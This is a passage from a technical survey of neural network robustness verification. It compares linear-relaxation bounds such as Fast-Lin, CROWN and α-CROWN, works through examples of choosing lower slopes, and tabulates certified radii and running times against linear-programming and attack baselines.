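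Neurify's relaxation is similar to Fast-Lin's but generally not the same. The rule that Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) give in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* keeps two affine functions of the input for each neuron, one below its pre-activation and one above, and relaxes each with a slope computed from that function's own range. The two functions coincide in the first hidden layer, where the rule gives Fast-Lin's lines, but they generally differ in later layers. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, also describes the relaxation as applying to both functions. However, Salman and colleagues write that Neurify produces the same numerical results as Fast-Lin, and Jovanović and colleagues also treat the two as equivalent.

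In the network with two hidden layers, the last hidden neuron has the lower function $x_1-1$, with range $[-2,0]$, and the upper function $x_1+1$, with range $[0,2]$. Neurify's slope for the lower function is therefore 0, while Fast-Lin uses $\tfrac12$ for the whole range $[-2,2]$. On the margin $0.5+\sigma(z)$, Neurify's rule gives a lower bound of 0.5, which is exact, and Fast-Lin gives $-0.5$. Fast-Lin can give the tighter bound on other margins, where its steeper lower line offsets a negative term.

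The claim of identical results probably comes from the papers' diagrams, which Salman and colleagues cite as evidence. Neurify's diagram shows the simplified case in which a single function describes the neuron, and the lines match in that case. Wang and colleagues say only that the concurrent work of Weng and colleagues uses a "similar" relaxation. When the relaxation fails to prove a property, Neurify also splits influential unstable neurons into on and off cases and checks each case with a linear solver.

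### What remains different

Fast-Lin and the dual network with its fixed slope compute the same bounds at every radius, but the binary search used by Weng and colleagues and the Newton's method used by Wong and Kolter can return different certified radii.

For the one-input margin $0.18-0.3x+\sigma(x-0.5)$ around $x_0=0$, the bound both methods compute is positive up to a radius of about 0.68, negative from there to 0.92, and positive again up to 1.36. Newton's method starting from zero first steps to 0.6 and then converges to about 0.68. A binary search between 0 and 2 first tests 1, where the bound is positive, and converges to about 1.36. Both radii are sound because the margin is positive for every input.

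The two papers also use the bounds for different purposes. Weng and colleagues evaluate networks that are already trained. Wong and Kolter want to train networks that are easy to certify, so they put the bounds for all rival classes into the training loss. Their Theorem 2 shows that this loss is at least as large as the worst loss anywhere in the ball. Every step of the computation, including the hidden-layer bounds, is differentiable, so gradient descent can reduce this loss directly. Fast-Lin's bound could be used in the same way, since the formulas are the same.

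Wong and Kolter also propose using the bounds to detect adversarial examples while the network is running. If an attacker moves a correctly classified input by at most $\varepsilon$ and changes its predicted class, the $\varepsilon$-ball around the altered input contains the original, which the network classifies differently. No sound method can therefore certify the altered input at that radius, so flagging every uncertified input catches all such attacks, but it also flags some harmless inputs.

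The difference that most affected later work is how each derivation treats the lower slope. Fast-Lin builds the chord slope into its inequality, so changing the slope requires deriving new bounds. Wong and Kolter's Theorem 1 leaves $\alpha$ free, so anyone can adjust the slopes without a new proof, although *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* points out that searching for the best slopes in this form is a nonconvex problem.

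## Choosing the slope of the lower line

Wong and Kolter's Theorem 1 allows different slopes for the lower line. Later methods use this freedom by changing only the lower slope and keeping the chord as the upper line. A better slope can certify a prediction at a radius where the chord's slope fails to certify it.

### Every slope from 0 to 1 is sound

Every line $\alpha y$ with $0\le\alpha\le 1$ is a lower bound on the ReLU, by the same two-case argument as for Fast-Lin's lower line: $\alpha y\le y$ when $y\ge 0$, and $\alpha y\le 0$ when $y<0$. A slope above 1 would put the line above the ReLU for $y>0$, and a negative slope would put it above the ReLU for $y<0$.

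Zhang and colleagues allow any upper line through $(l,0)$ that is at least as steep as the chord. The chord is the tightest of these, because the others all lie on or above it between $l$ and $u$. The lower lines, however, all cross at the origin. A steeper one is closer to the ReLU for positive inputs and further from it for negative inputs, so none is tightest everywhere. The slope that gives the best output bound depends on the rest of the network.

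Both 2018 methods use the chord slope for speed. Any other slope might give a tighter bound, but the coefficients would no longer be shared.

### The area rule of CROWN and DeepPoly

CROWN picks the slope that minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. To the right of 0, the gap is a triangle of area $(1-\alpha)u^2/2$, and to the left it is a triangle of area $\alpha l^2/2$. The total is

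$$\tfrac12\bigl[u^2+\alpha\,(l^2-u^2)\bigr],$$

which is linear in $\alpha$ and therefore smallest at 0 or 1. CROWN sets $\alpha=1$ if $u\ge|l|$ and $\alpha=0$ otherwise. From below, it thus treats a neuron with a mostly positive range as always on and one with a mostly negative range as always off. DeepPoly, a verifier published in 2019, also drops the requirement of equal slopes, and Le and colleagues describe its lower slope as a heuristic choice between 0 and 1.

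For a neuron with $l=-1$ and $u=3$, the chord slope is 0.75, and the region between Fast-Lin's two lines has area 3. The area rule gives a lower line of slope 1, which reduces the area to 2. The triangle relaxation, which uses the lower lines of slope 0 and slope 1 together, has area 1.5.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on fully connected networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, using four layers for MNIST and seven for CIFAR-10. They chose one rival class at random for each image and averaged the certified radius over 100 test images, leaving out misclassified ones.

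| Network | Norm | Fast-Lin radius | CROWN radius | Gain | Fast-Lin time | CROWN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | $\ell_1$ | 1.576 | 1.882 | 19% | 1.80 s | 3.54 s |
| MNIST | $\ell_2$ | 0.189 | 0.228 | 21% | 1.78 s | 3.79 s |
| MNIST | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 21% | 1.53 s | 3.57 s |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_1$ | 0.865 | 1.091 | 26% | 13.21 s | 22.43 s |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ | 0.0594 | 0.0750 | 26% | 12.57 s | 21.82 s |
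| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 26% | 8.98 s | 16.66 s |

CROWN takes longer because it computes a second family of matrices. Zhang and colleagues also found that the gains were larger on larger networks. One likely reason is that tighter bounds in an early layer narrow the ranges in every later layer.

### A smaller area can give a worse bound

These averages do not mean that CROWN beats Fast-Lin on every margin. In the running example, both neurons have the range $[-2\varepsilon,2\varepsilon]$, so every slope gives the same area, and CROWN's rule resolves the tie in favour of slope 1. The bound on $g$ is

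$$g\ \ge\ 0.5-2\varepsilon\max(\alpha_1,\alpha_2),$$

while the bound on $h$ uses only upper lines and does not depend on the lower slopes.

| Lower slope of both neurons | Bound on $g$ at $\varepsilon=1$ | Certified radius for $g$ | Bound on $h$ at $\varepsilon=1$ | Certified radius for $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (CROWN) | $-1.5$ | 0.25 | $-0.5$ | $5/6$ |
| $\tfrac12$ (Fast-Lin) | $-0.5$ | 0.5 | $-0.5$ | $5/6$ |
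| 0 | $0.5$ | no limit | $-0.5$ | $5/6$ |

CROWN therefore certifies this prediction up to a radius of 0.25, half of Fast-Lin's radius. Slope 0 gives the linear program's value for $g$, which is also the true minimum, and raises the certified radius for the whole prediction to $5/6$.

The area rule can choose a worse slope even when the areas aren't tied. If we add 0.2 to both pre-activations in $g$, each ranges over $[-1.8,2.2]$ at $\varepsilon=1$, and slope 1 has a strictly smaller area than slope 0. Yet slope 1 gives a bound of $-1.1$, while the chord slope of 0.55 gives $-0.38$ and slope 0 gives 0.5, which is still exact. The area rule minimizes the average gap over a neuron's whole range, but the output bound depends only on the gap at the worst input. Here, the worst input for the relaxed margin is at $x_1=-1$, where a steep lower line is far below the ReLU.

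The best slope can also lie strictly between 0 and 1. Take the earlier one-input margin $0.18-0.3x+\sigma(x-0.5)$ around 0. If the neuron is unstable, the lower bound is

$$0.18-0.5\,\alpha-\varepsilon\,|\alpha-0.3| .$$

At $\varepsilon=0.8$, the area rule sets the slope to 0, which gives a lower bound of $-0.06$. The chord slope of 0.1875 gives $-0.00375$. Slope 0.3 cancels the term $-0.3x$ and gives 0.03, the true minimum. The bound is also 0.03 at every larger radius, so this slope removes the gap between radii 0.68 and 0.92 where Fast-Lin fails.

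### Gradient ascent on the slopes

These examples suggest choosing the slopes by their effect on the output bound. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, do this by gradient ascent, in a method now usually called α-CROWN. Starting from slopes set by a fast rule, each iteration has three steps:

1. Carry the lines back to the input with the current slopes, and minimise the resulting affine function over the ball with the closed formula.
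2. Compute the gradient of this bound with respect to every slope by automatic differentiation, the technique that also computes gradients in network training.
3. Move the slopes a small step in the direction that raises the bound, and reset any slope that leaves $[0,1]$ to the nearer end.

The minimum over $\alpha$ in Xu and colleagues' printed formula for the lower bound should be a maximum. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026), which describes a newer implementation, correctly states the goal as maximising the lower bound.

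For $g$ at $\varepsilon=1$, suppose both slopes start at $\tfrac12$ and the step size is 0.25. Raising both slopes together lowers the bound, so the first step reduces them to 0.25, which raises the bound from $-0.5$ to 0. The second step reduces them to 0 and raises the bound to 0.5. A third step would make them negative, so the method resets them to 0.

The bound at every iteration is valid, so the optimiser can stop at any point and keep the best one found. Xu and colleagues ran 100 steps for the first bound on a problem and 10 for each later subproblem, stopping early once a bound was positive or no longer improved.

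Le and colleagues count one full backward pass for each of the $T$ steps of slope optimisation, with DeepPoly as the special case $T=0$. The best slopes for one rival class may be poor for another, so each margin may need its own optimisation. But the work is mostly matrix products, which graphics processors (GPUs) compute efficiently. Xu and colleagues report that the whole procedure is one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program.

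Gradient ascent may also miss the best slopes in a network with more than one hidden layer, because the slopes of different layers multiply each other and the output bound may have inferior local maxima. With one hidden layer and fixed pre-activation bounds, the output bound is a concave function of the slopes, so every local maximum is global.

### Why the best slopes reach the linear program

With the pre-activation bounds fixed, the last-layer LP sets the target for this search. By Theorem 1 and linear programming duality,

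$$\max_{\alpha\in[0,1]}J(\alpha)=\text{the minimum of the linear program}.$$

Wong and Kolter's proof has the exception described earlier, but a direct argument shows when the equality holds. Suppose that the constraints on earlier layers already keep every pre-activation $z$ between its bounds $l$ and $u$. Let $w_r$ be the coefficient of neuron $r$'s output in the margin. If $w_r$ is negative, the linear program pushes the output up to the chord. If $w_r$ is positive, it pushes the output down to $\max(z_r,0)$, which equals the largest value of $\alpha_r z_r$ over $\alpha_r$ in $[0,1]$. For the last hidden layer, with stable neurons and constants left out, the problem is therefore

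$$\min_{z}\ \max_{\alpha}\ \Bigl[\sum_{w_r<0}w_r d_r(z_r-l_r)+\sum_{w_r>0}w_r\alpha_r z_r\Bigr].$$

The expression in brackets is affine in $z$ for fixed $\alpha$ and affine in $\alpha$ for fixed $z$, and both variables range over closed, bounded, convex sets, so we can swap the minimum and the maximum by the minimax theorem. After the swap, we choose the slopes first and then minimise an affine function of the previous layer's outputs, which is the same problem with one layer fewer. Repeating this step down to the input gives the maximum of $J$ over all the slopes.

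*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes α-CROWN as a recursion of this kind, in which the bound for $k$ layers is a maximum over $\alpha$ of a bound for $k-1$ layers.

The assumption about $l$ and $u$ holds for bounds from interval arithmetic, Fast-Lin and α-CROWN. It can fail for bounds from a more exact method, such as the complete verifier in the earlier example. Xu and colleagues state the equality without this assumption.

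Reaching the linear program's value also helps binary search for a certified radius, which requires that a bound positive at one radius be positive at every smaller radius. Fast-Lin does not guarantee this, but the bound with the best slopes does when the network has one hidden layer. In that case a smaller ball always gives narrower pre-activation ranges, and the triangle for a narrower range lies inside the triangle for a wider one, so shrinking the ball never lowers the linear program's minimum.

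### How optimised slopes can beat the last-layer LP

The hidden-layer bounds are fixed in the last-layer LP, but in α-CROWN they also depend on lower slopes. Changing the slopes can narrow a hidden neuron's range, which lowers its chord and tightens the relaxation. As Xu and colleagues explain, a linear-programming solver can't adjust the bounds $l$ and $u$ in this way, because the chord constraint multiplies them by the neuron's values, and the problem would no longer be linear if they were variables.

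The margin $1.8+x_1-\sigma(z)$, with $z=\sigma(x_1+x_2)+\sigma(x_1-x_2)-1$, shows the effect. On the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 1, the last-layer LP gives $-0.2$ because it takes the range $[-2,2]$ for $z$ from Fast-Lin. If both first-layer neurons have lower slope $\alpha$, the lower limit of $z$ is $-1-2\alpha$, and its upper limit stays at 2. The chord slope of the second-layer neuron is then $2/(3+2\alpha)$, and the bound on the margin is

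$$0.8-\frac{2\,(1+2\alpha)}{3+2\alpha}.$$

| Slope $\alpha$ | Range of $z$ | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $[-3,2]$ | $-0.4$ |
| $\tfrac12$ | $[-2,2]$ | $-0.2$ |
| 0 | $[-1,2]$ | $0.13$ |

The final backward pass uses upper lines for all three neurons, so the lower slopes affect the bound on the margin only through the range of $z$. The bound is positive when $\alpha < 1/6$. At $\alpha=0$ it equals the value of the full LP, and computing it doesn't require a solver.

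α-CROWN can't exceed the full LP, though. For given hidden bounds, no choice of slopes beats the linear program, and the full LP has the narrowest hidden bounds that these triangles allow. Claims that optimised linear bounds are tighter than linear programming therefore refer to linear programs with hidden bounds from a cheaper method. That is also how to read *Beta-CROWN* (2021), an extension of α-CROWN to branch and bound, which reports generally better bounds than typical LP verifiers when it optimises the intermediate layers jointly.

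Xu and colleagues plotted the bound over 200 iterations of gradient ascent. At the start, with slopes from a fast rule, the linear program built on the same hidden bounds was much tighter than the backward pass. α-CROWN's bound soon became tighter than that linear program's. When they built a new linear program from the optimised hidden bounds, its value was slightly higher than α-CROWN's. This small difference is consistent with gradient ascent coming close to the best slopes for the final pass without reaching them.

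The plot is an illustration, but their timing experiments are broader. They put the bounds into a branch-and-bound verifier and ran it on three CIFAR-10 convolutional networks with between 3,172 and 6,244 ReLUs. The baseline, BaBSR, also uses branch and bound, but with linear programs. The table gives average solving times in seconds, with a one-hour limit per problem. The first three columns are for the smallest network, with problems grouped by how long BaBSR took to solve them.

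| Bounding method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs (BaBSR) | 522 | 1,335 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| Unoptimised slopes, in batches on a GPU | 587 | 1,470 | 3,014 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| Optimised slopes, in batches on a GPU | 11.9 | 42.0 | 634 | 375 | 81.6 |

The last two rows use the same hardware and batching, so comparing them shows the effect of optimising the slopes. Optimisation made the verifier about 50 times faster on the easy problems and about 5 times faster on the hard ones, though the time limit probably makes the gain on the hard problems look smaller than it is. Without optimisation, verification with the quickly computed bounds was slower than with the linear programs in every column, because the bounds were so loose that the search had to split far more cases.

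### Optimisable lines beyond the ReLU

For ReLU networks, α-CROWN depends on the fact that every slope in $[0,1]$ is sound without further checking. Work from 2026 extends this to other functions by computing the line's offset from its slope.

Many current networks use smooth activation functions, for which both lines can vary. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, take any slope $m$ and shift the line until it bounds the function $f$ on $[l,u]$. The offsets are

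$$b_{\text{upper}}(m)=\max_{l\le x\le u}\,[f(x)-mx],\qquad b_{\text{lower}}(m)=\min_{l\le x\le u}\,[f(x)-mx].$$

For a ReLU, a lower slope between 0 and 1 gives an offset of 0, and the chord slope $d$ gives an upper offset of $-dl$, so the formulas reproduce the lines used so far. For functions such as tanh, the maximum and minimum of $f(x) - mx$ lie either at an end of the range or at points where $f$ has slope $m$, which a formula gives. For others, such as Mish, the method encloses the function once between two piecewise linear functions and computes the offsets from those. Earlier methods needed a new soundness proof for each line, so gradient ascent took too much computation.

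In the best case, Kern and colleagues verified 7.8 times as many properties as state-of-the-art methods. They needed 154 lines of code for a set of activation functions that takes 1,340 lines in α-CROWN. They note that lines chosen to minimise area may not give the tightest output bound, which the example of $g$ also shows.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, multiply pairs of computed values $q$ and $k$. A plane can bound such a product from below in two standard ways, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the larger of the two is the better bound at each point. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use a ReLU to express this combination. One way to see how the slope enters is the identity

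$$\max(p_1,p_2)=p_1+\sigma(p_2-p_1)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,p_1+\alpha\,p_2 .$$

The lower slope $\alpha$ becomes a mixing weight between the planes. If $q$ and $k$ both range over $[-1,1]$, the planes are $-q-k-1$ and $q+k-1$, each with a minimum of $-3$. At $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the mixture is the constant $-1$, which is the true minimum of the product $qk$. Liu and colleagues tested both a fixed rule and an optimised choice on 10 sentiment analysis models, with 140 verification tasks each. Both, particularly the optimised choice, gave tighter results than the previous best method on most tasks, but they took longer.

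In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) apply the same idea to a neural network that controls a physical system. They enclose the system's equations of motion between piecewise linear surfaces, then bound each surface by a plane with freely chosen slopes. Whatever the slopes, checking the surface at its grid points gives an offset that makes the plane a sound bound. An optimiser can then adjust these slopes together with the network's, so the bounds reflect how the network and the physical system depend on each other over several time steps.

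Free slopes can also be used with constraints that link several neurons. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) adds such constraints to the linear program and gives each one a multiplier $\gamma\ge 0$ in the dual. The backward pass still gives a valid lower bound for every choice of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, so the same kind of gradient ascent can adjust both.

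## Measured tightness and running time

In 2018 and 2019, three groups measured how much tightness the fast bounds give up compared with solving linear programs. For any one image, the radii from the different methods should come out in a fixed order:

$$r_{\text{fast}}\le r_{\text{last-layer LP}}\le r_{\text{full LP}}\le r_{\text{true}}\le r_{\text{attack}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{fast}}$ is the radius from Fast-Lin or from the dual network with its fixed slope. The gap between $r_{\text{fast}}$ and the radius from the last-layer LP comes from the choice of slope. The gap between the last-layer LP and the full LP comes from loose hidden-layer bounds, and the gap between the full LP and the true radius comes from the triangle relaxation. An attack gives an upper limit on the true radius, because any adversarial example it finds lies at or beyond that radius.

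### Fast-Lin against linear programs

Weng and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and averaged each method's radius over 100 test images, skipping misclassified ones. They tested each image against one rival class at a time: the runner-up, a random class or the least likely class. All methods ran on a single thread of a 2.0 GHz Intel Xeon processor. Fast-Lin ran in Python, and Gurobi, a fast commercial solver, handled the linear programs. The notation $m\times[n]$ means $m$ layers with $n$ neurons each.

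On toy MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer, Reluplex could still find the exact $\ell_\infty$ radius.

| Network | Rival class | Fast-Lin | Last-layer LP | Full LP | Exact | Attack | Exact ÷ Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×[20] | Runner-up | 0.0191 | 0.0197 | 0.0197 | 0.04145 | 0.04384 | 2.2 |
| 2×[20] | Random | 0.0309 | 0.0319 | 0.0319 | 0.07765 | 0.08060 | 2.5 |
| 2×[20] | Least likely | 0.0448 | 0.0462 | 0.0462 | 0.11711 | 0.1224 | 2.6 |
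| 3×[20] | Runner-up | 0.0158 | 0.0168 | 0.0171 | 0.04234 | 0.04786 | 2.7 |
| 3×[20] | Random | 0.0229 | 0.0241 | 0.0246 | 0.06824 | 0.08114 | 3.0 |
| 3×[20] | Least likely | 0.0304 | 0.0319 | 0.0326 | 0.10449 | 0.11213 | 3.4 |

The paper's abstract gives the gap to the exact radius as "2-3X", which fits every row but the last. Solving the full linear programs exactly recovers only 2 to 5% of the distance between Fast-Lin and the exact radius, so the triangle relaxation causes nearly all the loss on these networks.

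According to the abstract, the fast methods are also more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex, and the speedup is well above that in most rows. Fast-Lin took 3 to 7 milliseconds per image. Reluplex took between 38 seconds and 6 minutes on the two-layer network and up to 12.6 hours on the three-layer one, nearly 7 million times as long as Fast-Lin.

Reluplex and the full LP were both infeasible on the larger networks, which leaves the last-layer LP and the attacks for comparison. These are the results for random rivals:

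| Network | Norm | Fast-Lin | Fast-Lip | Last-layer LP | Best attack | Fast-Lin time | Fast-Lip time | LP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2×[1024] | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.03083 | 0.02512 | 0.03386 | 0.1291 | 0.156 s | 0.219 s | 20.8 s |
| MNIST 2×[1024] | $\ell_2$ | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.752 | 1.878 | 0.128 s | 0.234 s | 195 s |
| MNIST 2×[1024] | $\ell_1$ | 3.88 | 5.10 | 4.47 | 17.26 | 0.139 s | 1.40 s | 48.1 s |
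| MNIST 3×[1024] | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.02216 | 0.01236 | 0.02428 | 0.1484 | 1.12 s | 1.11 s | 52.7 s |
| MNIST 3×[1024] | $\ell_2$ | 0.439 | 0.270 | 0.497 | 2.039 | 0.906 s | 0.914 s | 714 s |
| MNIST 3×[1024] | $\ell_1$ | 2.60 | 2.26 | 2.92 | 17.80 | 0.863 s | 3.84 s | 109 s |
| MNIST 4×[1024] | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.00823 | 0.00264 | – | 0.1303 | 2.25 s | 3.08 s | – |
| CIFAR-10 6×[2048] | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.00090 | 0.00007 | – | 0.01866 | 37.0 s | 119 s | – |
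| CIFAR-10 7×[1024] | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.00134 | 0.00008 | – | 0.0218 | 10.6 s | 29.2 s | – |

In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the last-layer LP gives a radius about 10% larger than Fast-Lin's, but it takes 133 times as long on the two-layer network and 47 times as long on the three-layer one. In the $\ell_2$ norm, the input constraint is quadratic. On the two-layer network, the solver then takes 195 seconds for an image, compared with 0.128 seconds for Fast-Lin, and gives a radius 19% larger.

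The paper claims that its methods are 33 to 14,000 times faster than methods based on linear programs, but this range combines different comparisons. The lower figure comes from comparing Fast-Lip with the last-layer LP in the $\ell_1$ norm, and the higher one from comparing Fast-Lin with the full LP on a toy network. On the larger networks, Fast-Lin is between 42 and 172 times faster than the last-layer LP in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, depending on the rival class. These ratios are for a single rival class, and Weng and colleagues point out that Fast-Lin's advantage grows when a prediction has to be certified against all nine.

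The gap exceeds "2-3X" on the larger networks. The best attack's radius is 4.2 times Fast-Lin's on 2×[1024], 6.7 times on 3×[1024] and 16 times on 4×[1024]. On the CIFAR-10 networks in the table, the ratio is 16 to 21. Some of this gap could come from weak attacks, since the true radius may be well below the attack's. On the toy networks, however, the attack's average radius was only 4 to 19% above the exact one.

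Weng and colleagues also ran CLEVER, a sampling method that estimates a lower bound on the radius without proving it. Its estimate was below the exact value in every toy-network comparison. On 4×[1024], it gives 0.0793, nearly ten times the radius Fast-Lin certifies. If this estimate is also below the exact value, the true radius is at least that large. CROWN's area rule raised the certified radius by 21% on a network of this size. The same gain here would still leave the certified radius at about 1/13 of the attack's.

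### Why Fast-Lip sometimes beats the linear program

Fast-Lin can never give a tighter bound than a last-layer LP that uses the same hidden-layer bounds. Fast-Lip is the only fast method that certifies a larger radius than the linear programs, and it does so only in $\ell_1$ rows for two-layer networks. On 2×[1024] with random rivals, its radius is 14% larger than the linear program's.

Fast-Lip bounds how quickly the margin can change. If the gradient of the margin has $q$-norm at most $L$ everywhere in the ball, the margin at distance $\varepsilon$ from the centre is at least its value at the centre minus $\varepsilon L$. The number $L$ is called a local Lipschitz constant. Fast-Lip computes an upper limit on it in three steps:

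1. Use Fast-Lin's pre-activation bounds to sort the neurons into always on, always off and unstable.
2. For each input coordinate, find the largest absolute value that the partial derivative could take if every unstable neuron could switch on or off independently. In deeper networks, carry these ranges from layer to layer as in interval arithmetic.
3. Take the $q$-norm of the resulting vector.

For the margin $h=2.5-\sigma(x_1+x_2)-\sigma(x_1-x_2)$ around 0, both neurons are unstable. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ lies between $-2$ and 0, and the derivative with respect to $x_2$ lies between $-1$ and 1. The largest absolute values are therefore $(2,1)$, and in the $\ell_2$ norm Fast-Lip gets $L=\sqrt5$ and the bound $2.5-2.24\,\varepsilon$. Fast-Lin and the exact linear program both give $2.5-2.41\,\varepsilon$, and the true minimum is $2.5-2\varepsilon$. Fast-Lip can beat the linear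 program because it doesn't use the triangle relaxation, so the relaxation's optimum doesn't limit it. On the margin $g$, which is only 0.5 at the center, Fast-Lip does worse than Fast-Lin, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $1/6$ compared with Fast-Lin's 0.5.

The norm affects Fast-Lip's tightness because step 2 overestimates each partial derivative separately. For an $\ell_1$ ball, $q=\infty$ and only the largest entry counts, but for an $\ell_\infty$ ball, $q=1$, so the errors from all 784 pixels of an MNIST image add up. Fast-Lip also gets looser with depth, which Weng and colleagues attribute to the many unstable neurons that the last layers of a deep network tend to have. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, Fast-Lip's radius is 17 times smaller than Fast-Lin's.

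A much cruder Lipschitz bound multiplies the norms of all the weight matrices. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm it gives only 0.00007 on 3×[1024], about 300 times less than Fast-Lin. But in the $\ell_2$ norm on 4×[1024] it gives 0.177 against Fast-Lin's 0.189, and it takes almost no time per image because the norms need computing only once.

### An unexplained difference between the two linear programs

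On 2×[20], the last-layer LP and the full LP give the same $\ell_\infty$ radii to four decimal places, probably because this network has only one hidden layer. Weng and colleagues define an $m$-layer network as having $m-1$ hidden layers. The pre-activation bounds of the first hidden layer are exact, so the full LP cannot tighten them.

Fast-Lin's running times fit this reading. Its hidden-layer bounds need $(m-1)(m-2)/2$ products of large matrices, which is 0, 1 and 3 products for two, three and four layers. The measured times are 0.156, 1.12 and 2.25 seconds, and the largest proportional increase, about sevenfold, comes with the first product. However, the paper also describes a four-layer MNIST network as having 4,096 hidden neurons, which is evidence against this reading because it would mean four hidden layers of 1,024.

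The two linear programs give different radii in the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ norms. They should agree here too, because with one hidden layer the first-layer bounds are exact in every norm. For random rivals, the last-layer LP gives an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.756 and an $\ell_1$ radius of 4.27, while the full LP gives 0.918 and 4.68. The paper does not explain the difference, which affects one of its main claims, that the fast bounds are within 35% of those from linear programs. The largest gaps, 31 to 34%, all come from comparisons with the full LP in the $\ell_2$ norm. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no gap exceeds 10%.

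### The dual bound against its own linear program

Wong and Kolter tested only the first inequality in the chain. They solved the linear program exactly for their MNIST convolutional network and compared its value with the dual network's bound. They did this for versions with random weights, with normal training and with robust training, which aimed for good dual bounds. They describe the bound as extremely tight on the robustly trained version, especially compared with the other two, and present the results as plots without summary numbers.

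This comparison measures only the looseness caused by fixing the slope, and the triangle relaxations could still be loose on all three networks. Attacks limit how loose the bound can be in total, because the true robust error is at least the error an attack causes. On the robustly trained MNIST network at $\varepsilon=0.1$, an attack caused 4.11% error and the robust error bound was 5.82%, so the bound is at most 1.71 percentage points too high.

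The results are even closer for a series of networks that recognise human activities from phone sensors. Each network has one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and Wong and Kolter trained each with its own $\varepsilon$. They attacked each network with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss.

| $\varepsilon$ in training and testing | Robust error bound | Error under attack | Difference in points | Error without attack |
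|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22.80% | 22.20% | 0.60 | 9.20% |
| 0.1 | 37.09% | 36.62% | 0.47 | 15.74% |
| 0.25 | 64.47% | 64.24% | 0.23 | 47.66% |
| 0.5 | 67.86% | 67.32% | 0.54 | 47.08% |
| 1 | 81.80% | 81.80% | 0 | 81.80% |

The true worst-case error lies between the error under attack and the robust error bound, so the bound is at most 0.6 points too high. The last row provides little evidence about tightness, because a network that gave the same answer to every input would also have three equal error rates.

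Wong and Kolter plotted the set of reachable outputs and the convex outer bound for random-weight networks with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and two outputs. The outer bound was close to the true set at $\varepsilon=0.05$ and became much looser by $\varepsilon=0.25$, as more neurons became unstable. In one case at the smallest radius, the first output ranged over $[1.81, 1.85]$, and the outer bound was close to that. A layer-by-layer bound that lets every neuron vary independently gave $[-11.68, 13.47]$, about 600 times as wide as the true range.

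### Twenty-two CPU-years of linear programs

Salman and colleagues made the full LP feasible on larger networks by running it on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They solved about 100 million linear programs, which took more than 22 CPU-years, or about seven seconds per program. They used ECOS, the fastest open-source solver they found. They estimate that ten images would take one processor about 11 days on a network with 10,000 neurons.

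Their first experiment measured robust error bounds on MNIST for $\ell_\infty$ balls. It compared three ways of training a network:

- NOR networks had ordinary training.
- ADV networks had adversarial training, which trains on adversarial examples from an attack. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps that raise the loss and moves the input back into the ball whenever it leaves.
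- LPD networks had Wong and Kolter's dual bound in their training loss.

MLP-A has one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and MLP-B has two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver ran with a one-hour time limit to find the exact answer. It timed out on some images, so the true error is known only to within a range.

| Network | $\varepsilon$ | Fast bound | Full LP | MILP range | PGD attack | Error without attack |
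|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOR-MLP-B | 0.03 | 75.85% | 65.70% | 20.43–48.67% | 20.37% | 2.05% |
| ADV-MLP-A | 0.1 | 67.50% | 60.14% | 14.36–30.81% | 11.51% | 4.18% |
| ADV-MLP-B | 0.1 | 71.34% | 61.59% | 16.25–34.37% | 15.86% | 3.33% |
| LPD-MLP-B | 0.1 | 18.32% | 17.24% | 14.45% | 13.39% | 4.09% |
| LPD-MLP-B | 0.2 | 41.67% | 37.50% | 36.33% | 33.85% | 15.72% |
| LPD-MLP-B | 0.3 | 66.85% | 60.17% | 59.85% | 57.29% | 39.22% |

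For ADV-MLP-B, the fast bound leaves 71.34% of the test images uncertified, although at most 34.37% are vulnerable. The full LP leaves 61.59% uncertified, which is still at least 27 percentage points above the true error. It removes 18 to 26% of the fast bound's excess, depending on where the true error lies in the MILP range.

ADV-MLP-A has a single hidden layer, so its pre-activation bounds are exact and looseness can't build up from layer to layer. The full LP still overestimates its error by at least 29 points, so triangle relaxations in one layer are enough to make the bound very loose.

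The second experiment measured certified radii on ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives some of the mean radii, in thousandths. CNN-SMALL has two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 100 neurons, and MLP-[9]-500 has nine hidden layers of 500 neurons each.

| Network | Training | Fast bound | Last-layer LP | Full LP | PGD attack | Attack ÷ full LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
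| MNIST CNN-SMALL | NOR | 14.98 | 16.29 | 18.87 | 52.70 | 2.8 |
| MNIST CNN-SMALL | ADV | 73.42 | 77.09 | 85.94 | 155.16 | 1.8 |
| MNIST CNN-SMALL | LPD | 153.17 | 160.83 | 160.83 | 226.72 | 1.4 |
| MNIST MLP-[9]-500 | NOR | 12.64 | 13.27 | 16.84 | 45.84 | 2.7 |
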